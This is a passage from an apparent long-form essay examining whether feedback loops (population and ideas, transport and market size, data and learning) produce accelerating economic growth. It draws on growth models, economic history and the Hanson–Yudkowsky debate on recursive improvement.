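Economists have offered several reasons for the fall in births. When wages rise, parents give up more income by spending time on children, and education becomes more worthwhile. *The Child Quantity-Quality Trade-Off and Endogenous R&D in Economic Growth* (Yi and Zhou, 2025) presents a model in which technological progress changes the rewards for skilled and unskilled work, which affects how many children parents have and how much they invest in each. The economy in the model passes through four phases, which Yi and Zhou call Malthusian, prosperous, aging and stagnating.

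World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s. Von Foerster's equation could not have predicted the peak because it left out income, which fits Hanson's complaint about models that pick two things that speed each other up and ignore the rest. Before the peak, though, the equation's pattern had held, at least roughly, for a very long time. Someone who rejected that pattern in 1800 because real populations can't become infinite would have failed to predict the fastest population growth in history.

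Even if people had kept having as many children as they could, population growth would have reached a ceiling, because a human generation takes around two decades or more. A minimum time for each cycle of the feedback loop turns hyperbolic growth into exponential growth, as with the uploaded engineers whose chips take at least a month to make. The growth rate of technology would then have settled at λn/β, with n at its biological maximum.

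A country can still increase its number of researchers when births fall, by moving more of its people into research. This can support growth for a long time, but the share of people doing research can't exceed 100%. After that, the number of researchers can grow only if the population does.

### When population falls

Jones (2022) asked what happens if population shrinks instead of levelling off. A constant population would keep discovering ideas, and living standards would rise without limit, though more and more slowly. If population falls at a constant percentage rate, living standards approach a ceiling. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result.

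This is because a shrinking population can do only a finite amount of future research. If population falls by 1% a year, all future generations together will live only as many person-years as today's population would live in a century. With λ = 1, β = 3 and technology now growing by 1% a year, that much research raises technology by a total of about 59%. With λ = 3/4 and β = 2, the total is about 90%. Even in Romer's model, where ideas do not get harder to find, income would level off at 2.7 times today's. Jones also let people choose how many children to have, and found that if a society waits too long to raise its birth rate, even an ideal planner would no longer choose to escape the decline.

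This future may be closer than it looked when Jones wrote. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the chance that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. In August 2026, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded in *Terra Incognita* that global fertility is probably already below the replacement rate. They expect slow growth to follow, and see no economic mechanism that pushes birth rates back up. According to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, they expect population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, which is about 30 years earlier and 1.3 billion lower than in the UN's central projection.

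The main recent evidence on the optimistic side comes from *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026), which compares birth rates in 1950 with economic growth between 1970 and 2020. Countries with one fewer birth per 100 people ended up with about 27% more output per working-age adult, after adjusting for initial income and population, and their total output was no lower. US regions showed a similar but weaker pattern in wages. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a shortage of young workers led firms to develop and adopt labour-saving technology. Places with lower birth rates did produce more patents for such technology.

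They also used deaths in the Second World War to separate the effect of having fewer young workers from that of having fewer people. Military deaths, which were mostly among the young, predicted higher output per worker later, whereas total war deaths predicted lower output. So the benefit seems to have come from the scarcity of young workers, and a smaller population may have been a drawback in itself.

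These results seriously challenge the assumption that ageing countries must do badly. They are weaker evidence against Jones, because ideas cross borders. A country with few births can, like Belgium, use inventions from everywhere else, so comparing countries cannot show what would happen if the whole world had fewer inventors. The period studied also ended before world population began to fall.

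Education might make up for some of the lost researchers. In *Endogenous depopulation and economic growth*, Bucci and Prettner (2025) used a growth model in which parents choose between having more children and educating each child better. They found that growth can continue with a falling population under certain conditions. In the idea production function, L would then measure researchers' ability as well as their number. If the number of researchers fell by 1% a year but each one's effective contribution rose by 2%, L would still grow by about 1%. This would be hard to sustain for centuries, since people can spend only so many years in school.

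### Is the population loop recursive?

Population and technology were clearly recursive, in the sense that each helped the other grow, until rising incomes began to reduce births. If recursion instead means accelerating growth, the loop was recursive for much of the time up to the 1960s but not since.

Kremer's equation also satisfies Yudkowsky's requirement that growth should depend on output rather than on the date, because the speed of population growth in it depends only on population. *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History* (Kuruc 2024) similarly replaces calendar time with person-years for technology. If λ is 1 and a constant share of people do research, the level of technology depends only on the total number of person-years lived so far. A world with half the population would make each discovery later, but after the same number of person-years. Yudkowsky measured chip progress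 against the engineers' thinking time for much the same reason.

Yet Yudkowsky would not have called this recursion in the sense he cared about, because each new person has the same kind of brain. His equation and his idea of a protected level therefore give opposite answers here, since a process can have r = 2 even if the minds doing the inventing never improve.

The brain changed somewhat over the million years Kremer studied. He started with *Homo erectus* because it made tools, and suggested that biological evolution might explain some of the early growth. In *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, Collins (2013) considers whether inventiveness itself evolved. But the growth rate rose most in the last few thousand years, when the brain had little time to change.

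In Kremer's equation, a better brain would mean a higher g. With a land share of one third, technology is proportional to the cube root of population. If inventiveness had risen in proportion to technology, r would therefore have increased from 2 to about 2.3. Better inventors would have strengthened the loop, but most of the acceleration in this model comes from the growing number of inventors.

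## Transport costs and the size of markets

A growing population includes more inventors and gives producers more customers. In Hanson's transport loop, cheaper freight also gives producers more customers, even if the population stays the same. Producers then specialise more, which makes freight cheaper still.

### From Smith's nails to Young's loop

Adam Smith described the first half of this loop in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), in the chapter "That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market". A full-time nail-maker could make 1,000 nails a day, or 300,000 a year, but could not have sold even 1,000 a year in the remote Scottish Highlands. So nobody there made only nails, and a country smith did every kind of ironwork.

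Smith thought that transport largely determined how many customers a trade could reach. He estimated that six or eight men with a ship could carry 200 tons of goods from London to Edinburgh and bring back as much in about six weeks. By road, the same job took 50 wagons, 100 men and 400 horses. He therefore expected industries to develop first on coasts and navigable rivers, and often to spread inland much later.

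The American economist Allyn Young argued in *Increasing Returns and Economic Progress* (1928) that the main benefit of dividing up work is that it turns a complicated job into simple steps, some of which a machine can do. But a machine is worth having only if it gets enough use. Making a hammer to drive a single nail would be wasteful, and Henry Ford's methods would have been absurdly expensive for a small number of cars.

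Young then argued that the size of a market depends on buying power, which in turn depends on production, because people pay for other people's goods by producing something themselves. For the whole economy, the market is therefore the same as total output. Specialisation raises output, and the extra output is a larger market that can support more specialisation. In Young's words, "the division of labour depends in large part upon the division of labour". Sandilands (2000) reads this as a claim that growth is itself a major source of growth.

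Young did not expect the process to accelerate without limit, because people need time to learn new trades, move to new places and build up capital. He thought that even an "industrial dictator" with perfect foresight could not fit half a century of ordinary progress into a few years. In the terms used for Fermi's reactor, this loop has a long generation time. Young added in a note at the end that without some other source of change the process would sooner or later stop.

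### A machine that needs more customers

A hypothetical workshop makes ploughs by hand for $5 each, while any village smith will make one for $6. Moving a plough costs 10 cents a mile, so the workshop can undercut smiths up to 10 miles away, an area of about 314 square miles. If each square mile needs two ploughs a year, the workshop sells 628. Its owner could rent a machine for $1,000 a year that would save $1 on every plough, but this would lose money because the machine would save only $628 a year.

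Now suppose a new canal halves the cost of freight. The workshop can reach customers 20 miles away, which quadruples the area it serves and the number of sales. The machine now saves more than it costs, so the owner rents it. If the owner passes the savings on to customers, lower prices let the workshop sell further away, and the extra sales spread the rent over more ploughs.

| Situation | Cost per plough, including rent | Reach (miles) | Ploughs sold a year |
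|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, freight at 10 cents | $5.00 | 10 | 628 |
| By hand, freight at 5 cents | $5.00 | 20 | 2,513 |
| With the machine, first price cut | $4.40 | 32 | 6,450 |
| Second price cut | $4.16 | 37 | 8,560 |
| Where the price cuts end | $4.11 | 38 | 8,960 |

Sales rise 14-fold, whereas cheaper freight alone would only have quadrupled them. But each price cut is much smaller than the last, because this machine cannot bring the cost below $4.

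The larger market also makes it more worthwhile to improve transport. Customers used to pay a total of about $420 a year to have the ploughs delivered. They now pay about $11,300, even though the rate per mile has halved. A better road that cut freight costs by a tenth would have saved them $42 a year before the canal, and would save them about $1,130 now. If the road costs $500 a year, it is worth building only in the larger market. Cheaper transport therefore enlarges the market, and the larger market justifies further improvements to transport, provided that somebody can collect the money from those who benefit.

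### Why growth can stop at the factory gate

Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto (2026), in *Transportation, Innovation and Growth*, built a growth model in which firms research how to make goods and can also research how to ship them. Many economic models treat shipping as if part of each load melted on the way, like an iceberg. Cheaper production then automatically makes shipping cheaper, because the lost goods cost less to replace. Coffey and colleagues added a per-unit shipping cost that stays the same when production gets cheaper.

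Suppose a product costs $4 to make and $1 to ship. Halving the production cost lowers the total from $5 to $3, a fall of 40%. Once production costs only 25 cents, halving it again lowers the total by 10%, and once it costs 1 cent, halving it lowers the total by about 0.5%. In the model, each halving takes the same amount of research. But the total never falls below $1, so sales approach a limit and firms eventually stop doing research. The only growth left comes from a rising population, which supports more firms and a wider variety of goods.

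If firms also improve shipping, they can halve both costs each time, which halves the total. Each kind of research makes the other more valuable, since a fall in production costs matters more to the final price when shipping is cheap. In the long run the two costs fall together, and the economy grows at a steady rate.

That steady rate depends on the model's assumption that a firm's researchers become more productive in proportion to the knowledge its industry already has. This corresponds to β = 0 in the idea production function, so ideas never get harder to find. The model gives a good reason why neglected transport could hold back growth, but it doesn't show that research on transport and manufacturing would be enough to sustain growth if ideas did get harder to find.

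Coffey and colleagues also applied the model to long-run history. In the model, firms start out too small for research to be worthwhile. Their sales grow with the population, and past a threshold they begin to improve shipping, and later production. Places with worse transport start improving shipping sooner because they have more to save. Young had similarly argued that an expensive advance often has to wait until the expected benefits are large enough.

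The model also helps to distinguish a level effect, which makes an economy richer than it would have been but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged, from a growth effect, which permanently raises that rate. In the analysis, a one-time fall in the cost of shipping each unit has only a level effect. Growth can speed up for a while, but then it returns to its old rate, with productivity permanently higher. The paper's abstract goes further than the analysis supports by attributing both effects to cheaper shipping. Making transport research more productive even lowers long-run growth in the case that Coffey and colleagues analyse, because firms shift some of their effort away from manufacturing research.

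### What railways added to American output

In 1964, the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated what the United States would have lost in 1890 if it had had to rely on waterways and wagons instead of railways. He counted the extra cost of transport and the value of farmland that he assumed people would have abandoned. The total came to 2.7% of national output, equivalent to a one-year delay for an economy growing by 2.7% a year.

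Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation*, explains that comparing counties with and without railways is not enough, because railways were almost everywhere and their effects spread to places without them. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, instead calculated each county's "market access", which measures how cheaply it could trade with all other counties and gives more weight to larger markets. They estimated how changes in market access affected the value of farmland, then calculated the effect of removing every railway from the 1890 network. Farmland would have lost 60% of its value, equivalent to an annual loss of 3.2% of output.

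Their estimate is larger than Fogel's partly because land can lose value without being abandoned. A farm that could still ship its wheat by river, but to fewer buyers, would have been worth less. The two results are still close, considering how different the methods are.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, got much larger figures because they dropped both earlier studies' assumption that the economy already used its resources efficiently. In an efficient economy, an extra dollar spent on labour or materials produces about a dollar's worth of goods. They estimated from county census data on manufacturing that an extra dollar typically produced $1.20 to $1.33 worth. Firms were too small, perhaps because they had trouble borrowing or kept their prices high. When railways encouraged them to expand, the country gained the value of the extra output above its cost, as well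 as the savings on freight.

With the same population but no railways, national productivity in 1890 would have been an estimated 5.5% lower. Adding Fogel's 2.7% for transport itself brings the loss to about 8%. In a second estimate, the US population is smaller, so that those who remain are as well off as people were with railways. Productivity then falls by 27% and the population by about two thirds. But the missing immigrants would have produced something in other countries, so the 27% overstates the world's gain from the railways.

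Two of Hornbeck and Rotemberg's other results suggest that the loop was weak. First, they attribute most of the gain to firms using more labour and materials, and did not find that railways made counties better at turning these into goods. Young's argument requires larger markets to improve methods of production, but this result is only limited evidence against it because their national estimates leave out new inventions and specialisation within firms. Second, they estimate that the $8 billion invested in railways brought society a return of 48% a year. The railways themselves captured only 7% of that return, or about 3.4% a year on the investment. Most of the benefit went to people who did not have to pay for the next railway, so private investors had much less reason to build one than the total benefit would suggest.

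### A century of cheaper freight

Rail freight kept getting cheaper long after the network was built. Glaeser and Kohlhase (2004), in *Cities, regions and the decline of transport costs*, found that it cost 18.5 cents per ton-mile in 1890 and 2.3 cents by about 2001, after adjusting for inflation. Trucking prices hardly changed between 1947 and 1985, but then fell from 38 cents per ton-mile to 28 by 1999, after the government deregulated the industry. The average cost of all freight fell more slowly than these figures might suggest, because many shippers switched from trains to trucks, which cost more than ten times as much per ton-mile but are faster and more flexible.

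Rail costs have halved three times. The first halving saved about 9.3 cents per ton-mile, the second 4.6 and the third 2.3. All future improvements together cannot save more than the remaining 2.3 cents. Freight has grown, so each cent saved per ton-mile is worth more, but the economy has grown too. According to Glaeser and Kohlhase, transport fell from 8% of US output in 1929 to 3% in 1990, or to about 2.3% without air travel. Halving a cost equal to 8% of output saves 4% of output, but halving one equal to 2.3% saves only about 1.2%.

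Freight charges may understate the full cost of distance. *Transportation Costs and the Spatial Organization of Economic Activity* (Redding and Turner, 2014) cites a finding that three quarters of shipments by US mining, manufacturing and wholesale firms, measured by value, begin and end in the same zip code. Firms may have other reasons to be close together, such as exchanging ideas, or delays may cost them more than freight does.

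Coşar, Osotimehin and Popov (2024), in *The Long-run Effects of Transportation Productivity on the US Economy*, estimated the wider effects with a model of 18 regions and seven sectors. Productivity in freight transport rose by 59% between 1947 and 2016, compared with 32% in the rest of the private economy. By returning transport to its 1947 productivity in the model, they estimated that the improvement up to 2017 had raised Americans' welfare by 3.3%, which is 2.3 times what transport's share of output would imply. Goods must be delivered before anyone can use them, and industries depend on deliveries from one another, so better transport helps at many stages of production.

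The gains were also uneven. Output in the Northeast fell as people moved to regions whose access to markets had improved more. In the plough example, some of the workshop's new sales replace sales by village smiths. Few studies can separate new growth from activity that has moved from elsewhere, but Redding and Turner report that those that can suggest the two are often about equally important. Growth near a new railway is therefore poor evidence of how much the whole country gained.

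### Equipment that opens new land

Hanson's related case is tougher equipment, which lets people farm and mine in more places and so obtain the materials for more equipment. Opening land can add a lot to an economy. Atack and Margo, in *Agricultural Improvements and Access to Rail Transportation*, report that American farms gained more than 100 million acres in the 1850s, and that farmers turned almost 50 million acres of wild land into productive farmland. But their study is about access to railways, so it does not show how much of this came from better equipment. People tend to use the best and most accessible land first, so as they move on to poorer soil and deeper ore, each new machine brings in less material for making others. Once a machine brings in less than it took to build, the loop can no longer sustain itself. Better designs can postpone this, but then the growth depends on new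 ideas as well as new land.

### A higher level or faster growth?

The table spreads each estimate over the period in which the improvement took place, counting the railway age as the 60 years from 1830 to 1890.

| Estimate | Total effect | Average per year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel, railways | 2.7% | 0.05 |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck, railways | 3.2% | 0.05 |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, same population, plus Fogel's figure | 8.2% | 0.14 |
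| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, smaller population | 27% | 0.5 |
| Coşar and colleagues, freight since 1947 | 3.3% | 0.05 |

Only the fourth figure would have made much difference to growth in a typical year, and much of it comes from people moving to the United States. These contributions also end when transport stops improving. McCloskey (2009) makes a similar argument about Britain in *Bourgeois Dignity and Liberty*. If transport is 10% of output and becomes 50% better on half of all routes, output gets a one-time increase of 2.5%, whereas British incomes rose 16-fold. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's results suggest that such calculations can miss large indirect gains, but even a gain ten times as big would explain little of a 16-fold rise.

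None of these estimates could have detected a permanent rise in the growth rate, because each compares the level of output or welfare with and without an improvement. Freight costs fell for most of the twentieth century, so if each fall had permanently raised the growth rate, growth should have kept speeding up. Postwar productivity growth, which Jones cited as evidence against Romer's model, did not speed up. Something else could have offset the effect of cheaper freight, but the measurements provide no evidence of a large permanent effect to offset.

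The best case for a permanent effect of lower transport costs concerns the beginning of modern growth. Delventhal (2017), in *The Globe as a Network*, divided the world's habitable land into 2,249 areas and modelled trade, migration and the spread of ideas between them. In the model, population growth uses up every gain in income while transport costs are above a threshold. Once costs fall below it, people move out of farming, ideas spread faster and growth continues. When Delventhal lowered transport costs roughly as they had fallen since the year 1000, growth took off around 1800, starting in Europe.

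If this is right, cheaper transport once changed the growth rate by helping to start the loop between population and ideas. But the model predicts too little growth in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand after 1800, and many other things changed around that time. Delventhal took the fall in transport costs as given, so the model does not test whether larger markets helped fund better transport.

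Markets and transport are therefore recursive in the loosest of the three senses, because each helps the other to grow. They do not meet the definition that requires accelerating growth, except perhaps for a while after a major improvement such as the railway. The feedback also weakens as transport gets cheaper and markets expand, because freight costs can fall no further than zero and a market can include at most the whole population. Beyond that point, the market can still grow as people produce more, but not through cheaper transport.

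## Data storage and the tracking of business processes

Hanson's third case is cheaper data storage. Suppose a bakery records the oven temperature for every batch and how many loaves it throws away. It can then study what spoils bread, compare its two ovens, and pay a bonus to the baker who wastes least. If the records save more than they cost, the bakery can spend some of the savings on recording more, such as what customers buy at each hour. The loop stays strong only if each new set of records pays off about as well as the last.

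### Cheaper records

Storage costs have fallen far faster than freight costs. The cost of rail freight took over a century to halve three times. According to Dudley (1999), in *Communications and economic growth*, integrated circuits cut the cost of storing information by about 30% a year throughout the 1970s and 1980s. At that rate, the cost halves about every two years and falls more than a thousandfold in 20 years.

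Economic growth did not speed up as storage got cheaper. US output grew by 3.72% a year from 1950 to 1973 and by 2.32% a year from 1973 to 1984. Many other things changed in those years, so the slowdown does not show that cheaper storage was useless. But if the feedback loop had been strong, such a steep fall in the cost of storage should have had some visible effect on growth.

It may not have done so partly because storage is only part of the cost of using information. In Dudley's model, output also depends on the cost of sending information and of decoding it into something people can understand. A firm that can store a million delivery slips for free gains little if a clerk still has to read them one by one.

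Dudley was testing the Canadian historian Harold Innis's idea that communications technology and economic growth had driven each other for centuries. Around 800, clerics at Charlemagne's court began to standardise Latin, which made accurate records cheaper to keep. Western Europeans generally adopted the new standard only from about 1000, and their population grew unusually fast between 1150 and 1250. Dudley also links the rapid growth of the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries to new ways of communicating. Three coincidences in a thousand years are weak evidence of causation. If the connection is real, though, cheaper records took centuries to have their full effect.

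### Computers in trucks

American trucking gives a much closer view of how recording changes output. Trucking firms began to install on-board computers in the late 1980s, and the US Census Bureau surveyed truck owners about them. The table shows the two kinds of computer, with 1992 prices from *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard, 2004).

| Device | What it recorded | When the firm saw the data | Price |
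|---|---|---|---|
| Trip recorder | Engine starts and stops, speed, hard braking, engine faults | When the driver returned to base | About $500 |
| Vehicle management system | All of this, plus the truck's location | Almost at once | $3,000–4,000, or about $150 a month |

The records first let firms reward careful driving. A steady, moderate speed is best for a truck, but a driver may prefer to go fast and then take a longer break, and firms used to have no way of checking. One solution was to use drivers who owned their trucks, since they paid for the wear themselves. But an owner can refuse a load, which makes it harder for the dispatcher to match trucks with profitable return loads. Once a computer recorded the speed, a firm could own the truck and still insist on careful driving.

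Baker and Hubbard found that fewer drivers owned their trucks where on-board computers spread, especially on long hauls, which gave drivers the most opportunity to speed and then rest. Trucks with the computers also used less fuel per mile. The difference was larger for employed drivers than for owners, as one would expect if owners already drove carefully.

The devices also affected whether companies moved goods in their own trucks or hired a trucking firm, but they did not push the whole industry towards either choice. Baker and Hubbard found in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* that better monitoring of drivers favoured companies' own fleets, while better matching of trucks to loads favoured trucking firms.

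Better matching had the largest measured effect on output. Dispatchers could reach trucks by radio only within about 25 miles. Beyond that, drivers stopped to phone in every three or four hours, so a dispatcher might hear of a nearby load without knowing which truck could take it. Mobile phones helped in the 1990s, but their coverage had gaps and, unlike the more advanced devices, they did not put trucks' positions into a computer.

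In *Information, Decisions, and Productivity*, Hubbard estimated that trucks with these devices travelled 12.7% more miles with cargo in 1997, for each period they were in use, than trucks with no on-board computer. This came to about 8,200 extra loaded miles a year per truck, or five fewer empty or idle hours in a 40-hour week. About a quarter of trucks had the devices, so the industry-wide gain was about 3.3%, which Hubbard valued at $16 billion a year. Trip recorders had no clear effect on loaded miles. Most of the gain therefore came from getting information to dispatchers in time to act on it, and cheap storage alone would not have produced it.

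Firms chose which trucks got the devices, and they may have picked trucks that were already busier. Hubbard tried to remove this effect by separating how often a truck was on the road from how many loaded miles it covered while there. Adding controls for the goods a truck carried and the state where it was based hardly changed the result. The 1992 survey showed no gain. If the best-run firms had simply bought the devices first, their trucks should have looked better that year too. But each survey sampled different trucks and did not identify their owners, so Hubbard could not compare the same firm before and after adopting the devices. He could not rule out that the firms that adopted them between 1992 and 1997 were unusually good at finding loads.

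If the estimate is right, the savings could easily have paid for more recording. Hubbard estimated that a truck cost about $12,000 a month to run and that the most popular advanced device cost $100. A gain of 12.7% could be worth more than $1,000 a month. But a second device on the same truck would have given the dispatcher no new information, because a truck has only one location. Firms could have equipped more trucks, but the benefit would have been smaller. About 15% of the fleet, mostly trucks carrying general goods over long distances, accounted for 73% of the benefit, and Hubbard thought the benefit to the average truck was probably close to zero.

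The effect on national growth was small. Trucking was about 6% of the US economy, so a 3.3% gain in trucking was worth about 0.2% of national output. Over the five years between the surveys, that would have added 0.04 percentage points a year to growth, close to the lower estimates for railways.

### Customers who leave data behind

Trucking firms had to buy equipment to get their records, but many firms now collect data as a by-product of selling things. An online shop uses its sales data to learn what customers want and improve its service, which attracts more customers and produces more data. Could this loop keep an economy growing?

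*A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) treats data as information that helps a firm predict. Each firm in the model must choose a way of producing, and the best choice keeps changing. The further the firm's choice is from the best one, the worse its product. Each sale gives the firm a rough clue about what the best choice will be next.

A bakery deciding how many loaves to bake faces a similar problem. Suppose daily demand varies at random around a fixed average, typically by 10 loaves, and the bakery estimates the average from past sales.

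| Days on record | Typical forecast error (loaves) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 11.2 |
| 16 | 10.3 |
| 64 | 10.1 |
| Unlimited | 10.0 |

The first few days of records remove most of the forecast error that records can remove. Even with a century of receipts, the bakery's forecast would still be off by about 10 loaves, because nobody can predict which customers will stay home.

In practice, average demand changes too, so old records lose their value. Farboodi and Veldkamp measure a firm's knowledge by its precision, Ω, which is 1 divided by the expected squared error of its estimate. If the best choice drifts at random, then

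next period's Ω = 1/(1/Ω + v) + n/e

Here v measures how far the best choice drifts in one period, n is the number of new observations, and e measures how noisy each one is. The first term is what remains of old knowledge, and the second is what new data add. The first term cannot exceed 1/v, however large Ω becomes, so a firm that knows more loses a larger share of its knowledge each period.

Suppose the bakery's average demand drifts by about 2 loaves a day, so v is 4, and suppose e is 100. With one observation a day, the bakery can never estimate the average to within less than about 4.3 loaves, however long it keeps records. Four bakeries with the same average demand could reduce this to 2.9 loaves by pooling their sales figures, but the typical error in each bakery's daily forecast would fall only from 10.9 loaves to 10.4.

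While data are scarce, the loop can still make a firm's growth accelerate for a time. A new firm with few data makes a poor product, sells little and so learns little, but as its product improves, it sells more and learns faster. It may therefore be worth selling at a loss at first, or giving away an app in return for customers' data. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this with Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it made large profits. Eventually, new data only replace what has gone out of date, and growth stops. Someone who saw only the accelerating phase could easily mistake it for the start of explosive growth.

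The loop can also be strong for one firm while the economy as a whole gains nothing, as when a shop uses data only to lure customers away from its rivals. Farboodi and Veldkamp include this as an extreme case.

Data of this kind could sustain growth forever only if perfect forecasts made infinite output possible and nothing that matters to production were truly random. Farboodi and Veldkamp find both conditions implausible. Even people who knew exactly what tomorrow would bring could at best produce today what they would otherwise have produced tomorrow, which is a finite amount.

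The June 2026 version of their paper describes one exception, data that help with research. Suppose that each year's research raises the quality of a product by 3 units, minus the square of the firm's forecasting error. With an error of 1, quality rises by 2 units a year and can keep rising forever. But even with no error, it rises by only 3 units a year. Data can sustain growth in this case, but they cannot make it accelerate without limit. The result assumes that ideas never get harder to find, so research can always add as much as it did before.

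In the same version, they estimate that official figures understated US output by 3–6% each year from 2003 to 2018 because the figures leave out the value of the data that customers hand over. If the gap widened from 3% to 6% over that period, counting the missing value would add about 0.2 percentage points a year to measured growth, which is substantial but far from runaway growth.

### One set of data, many users

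*Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) starts from the fact that data, like ideas, are nonrival, so any number of firms can train their software on the same million labelled photographs.

In their model, a firm's output is proportional to the amount of data it uses raised to the power η (the Greek letter eta). Suppose some outside improvement raises output by 1%. Customers then generate 1% more data, which raises output by a further η%, which generates more data again. The total gain is

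1 + η + η² + … = 1/(1 − η)

This is the same sum as for the compiler that optimizes itself, with η as the multiplication factor. Jones and Tonetti suggest that η is between 0.03 and 0.10, far below the threshold of 1. At those values, the loop turns a 1% gain into a gain of 1.03% to 1.11%.

Sharing data can matter more than the loop. If every firm could use ten times as much data for the same output, the model implies a one-time rise in output of 7% to 29%. In the long run, income per person grows in proportion to population growth, because more people generate more data and invent more products. With η between 0.03 and 0.10, data add only 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points to income growth for each percentage point of population growth.

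Farboodi and Veldkamp object that this approach treats data as directly raising productivity. Each doubling of data then raises output by the same percentage forever, although forecasts can't keep improving that way. Jones and Tonetti suspect that their main results about sharing would still hold if the returns to data had a limit, and they chose their formula partly because it is easy to work with. They also cite a study of Amazon's sales forecasts, which improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on a product, so doubling the improvement took four times as many weeks of data. Data on more products in the same category hardly helped, so pooling data may achieve less than the model implies.

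Engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs, but a firm can encrypt a large collection of data and monitor who uses it. In the model, firms may hoard data because sharing it would help a competitor replace them. A leading firm could keep its data even if everyone knew its methods. Hanson's expectation that gains will spread is therefore less secure for data than for designs.

### Better learning by the same people

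Of Hanson's three cases, this one comes closest to changing how improvements are made. A larger population makes more attempts at invention, and a larger market makes more of them worthwhile, but records help people learn more from each attempt. A dispatcher with records of last month's routes can see which decisions left trucks empty. In Yudkowsky's scheme, this is a gain in efficiency, like the one that came from science.

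The records mostly improved trucking, though, and did much less to improve the use of records. There was some second-round progress. Hubbard suggests that the devices paid off by 1997 but not by 1992 partly because new software showed trucks' positions on a map instead of as text, and partly because dispatchers needed time to learn how to use the information. But trucking firms generally bought their software from other companies, much as Engelbart's team depended on outsiders for most of its progress. The dispatchers' brains also remained a protected level, and cheaper disks did not help them think of better schedules.

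In Jones and Tonetti's account of self-driving cars, records of expert drivers train the program that drives the car, so nobody has to work out the driving rules by hand. The data are an input, and the program they help to produce is an idea that any number of cars can use. But getting better at driving does not make the program better at designing programs that learn. The feedback would reach the meta level only if the results also improved the method of learning.

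Hanson, in *Foom Debate, Again*, attributed the three past jumps in growth mainly to better ways of sharing innovations. Cheap storage makes innovations easier to share, so it should have been a better candidate than most for causing a fourth jump. That no fourth jump has happened so far supports Hanson's view that a promising new feedback loop is usually not enough. It is weaker evidence about a machine that could use its records to redesign how it learns, because none of these firms could redesign how its employees learn.

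## Why many feedback loops can add up to steady growth

Larger populations, wider markets and cheaper records all helped economies to grow, but only the population loop seems to have made growth accelerate for long. In his second premise, Hanson generalizes from such cases and expects loops to usually add up to steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. The historical examples support this expectation better than the mathematics of combined loops does.

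### Two factors that help each other

The smallest system of this kind has two factors, X and Y, which might be technology and machinery:

dX/dt = X^a Y^b

dY/dt = X^c Y^d

The exponents a and d measure how much each factor's level affects its own improvement. Suppose both are below 1, so either factor's growth would slow if the other stayed constant. The exponents b and c measure the cross effects, which are how much each factor helps the other improve.

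Dividing the first equation by X gives X's percentage growth rate, Y^b/X^(1−a). This rate stays constant only if Y^b and X^(1−a) grow equally fast. So if Y grows by 1% a year, X's growth settles at b/(1−a) percent. Likewise, if X grows by 1% a year, Y's growth settles at c/(1−d) percent.

Now follow the growth once round the loop. Growth of 1% in Y supports growth of b/(1−a) percent in X, which in turn supports growth in Y of

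bc/((1−a)(1−d)) percent

If this is more than 1%, the two factors keep speeding up each other's growth, and both reach infinity in finite time. If it is less than 1%, growth slows. So growth explodes if bc > (1−a)(1−d), is exponential if the two sides are equal, and is slower than exponential otherwise.

The table shows what happens if a and d are both 0.5. X and Y both start at 1 and initially grow 2% a year. Because they stay equal, each follows the single growth equation, with r equal to 0.5 plus the cross effect.

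| Cross effects (b and c) | r | Level after 250 years | Level after 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 12 | 36 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 1,024 | infinite |

A feedback loop can raise X a great deal without making its growth accelerate. With cross effects of 0.4, X is 28 times as high by year 500 as it would have been without Y's effect on it, but its growth rate has halved, from 2% a year to 1%. With cross effects of 0.6, the growth rate has already doubled by year 250.

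The condition depends on the product of the cross effects, so measuring one of them is not enough. If b is 1.2, doubling Y more than doubles the speed at which X improves. But if c is 0.2, the product is 0.24, just below the threshold of 0.25, and growth slows. Estimates of how much railways raised output have this limitation, because they don't measure how much the extra output helped railways improve.

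### More factors do not average out

Hanson objected that anyone can pick two things that speed each other up, ignore the rest, and get equations that go to infinity. Ignoring the rest is risky, but if the neglected factors also help, including them makes an explosion more likely. Suppose each factor has an exponent of 0.5 on its own level and 0.1 on every other factor's level. With three such factors, r is 0.7 and growth slows. With six, r is 1, and with seven it is 1.1. Dozens of factors that all speed each other up would not settle into exponential growth unless something else held them back.

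Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, studied economies that invest output in increasing every input, including technology. His account for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked, gives a simple version. An economy starts with one unit each of people, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Twice as many people, machines and skills double output, and better technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so each input rises from 2 units to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. On the same assumptions, the next generation multiplies output by 49.

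Inputs also wear out, which makes the starting point matter. In one of Roodman's simulations, an economy begins with plenty of people but only 0.03117 units of everything else. It barely changes for centuries and then explodes. A second economy, starting with 0.03107 units, stays poor and decays. When Roodman added natural resources that production uses up, output exploded about a thousand years earlier, but then the resources ran out and output crashed to zero. So an opposing force can stop an explosion without producing steady growth.

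### The problem of exact equality

Steady growth is hard to get from equations like these. Following a 2007 result by the economist Jakub Growiec, Roodman shows that an economy in which output feeds every input can grow at a constant positive rate only if its exponents satisfy an exact equality. In the two-factor example, only cross effects of exactly 0.5 give steady growth. This raises the question of why real economies would meet such an exact condition.

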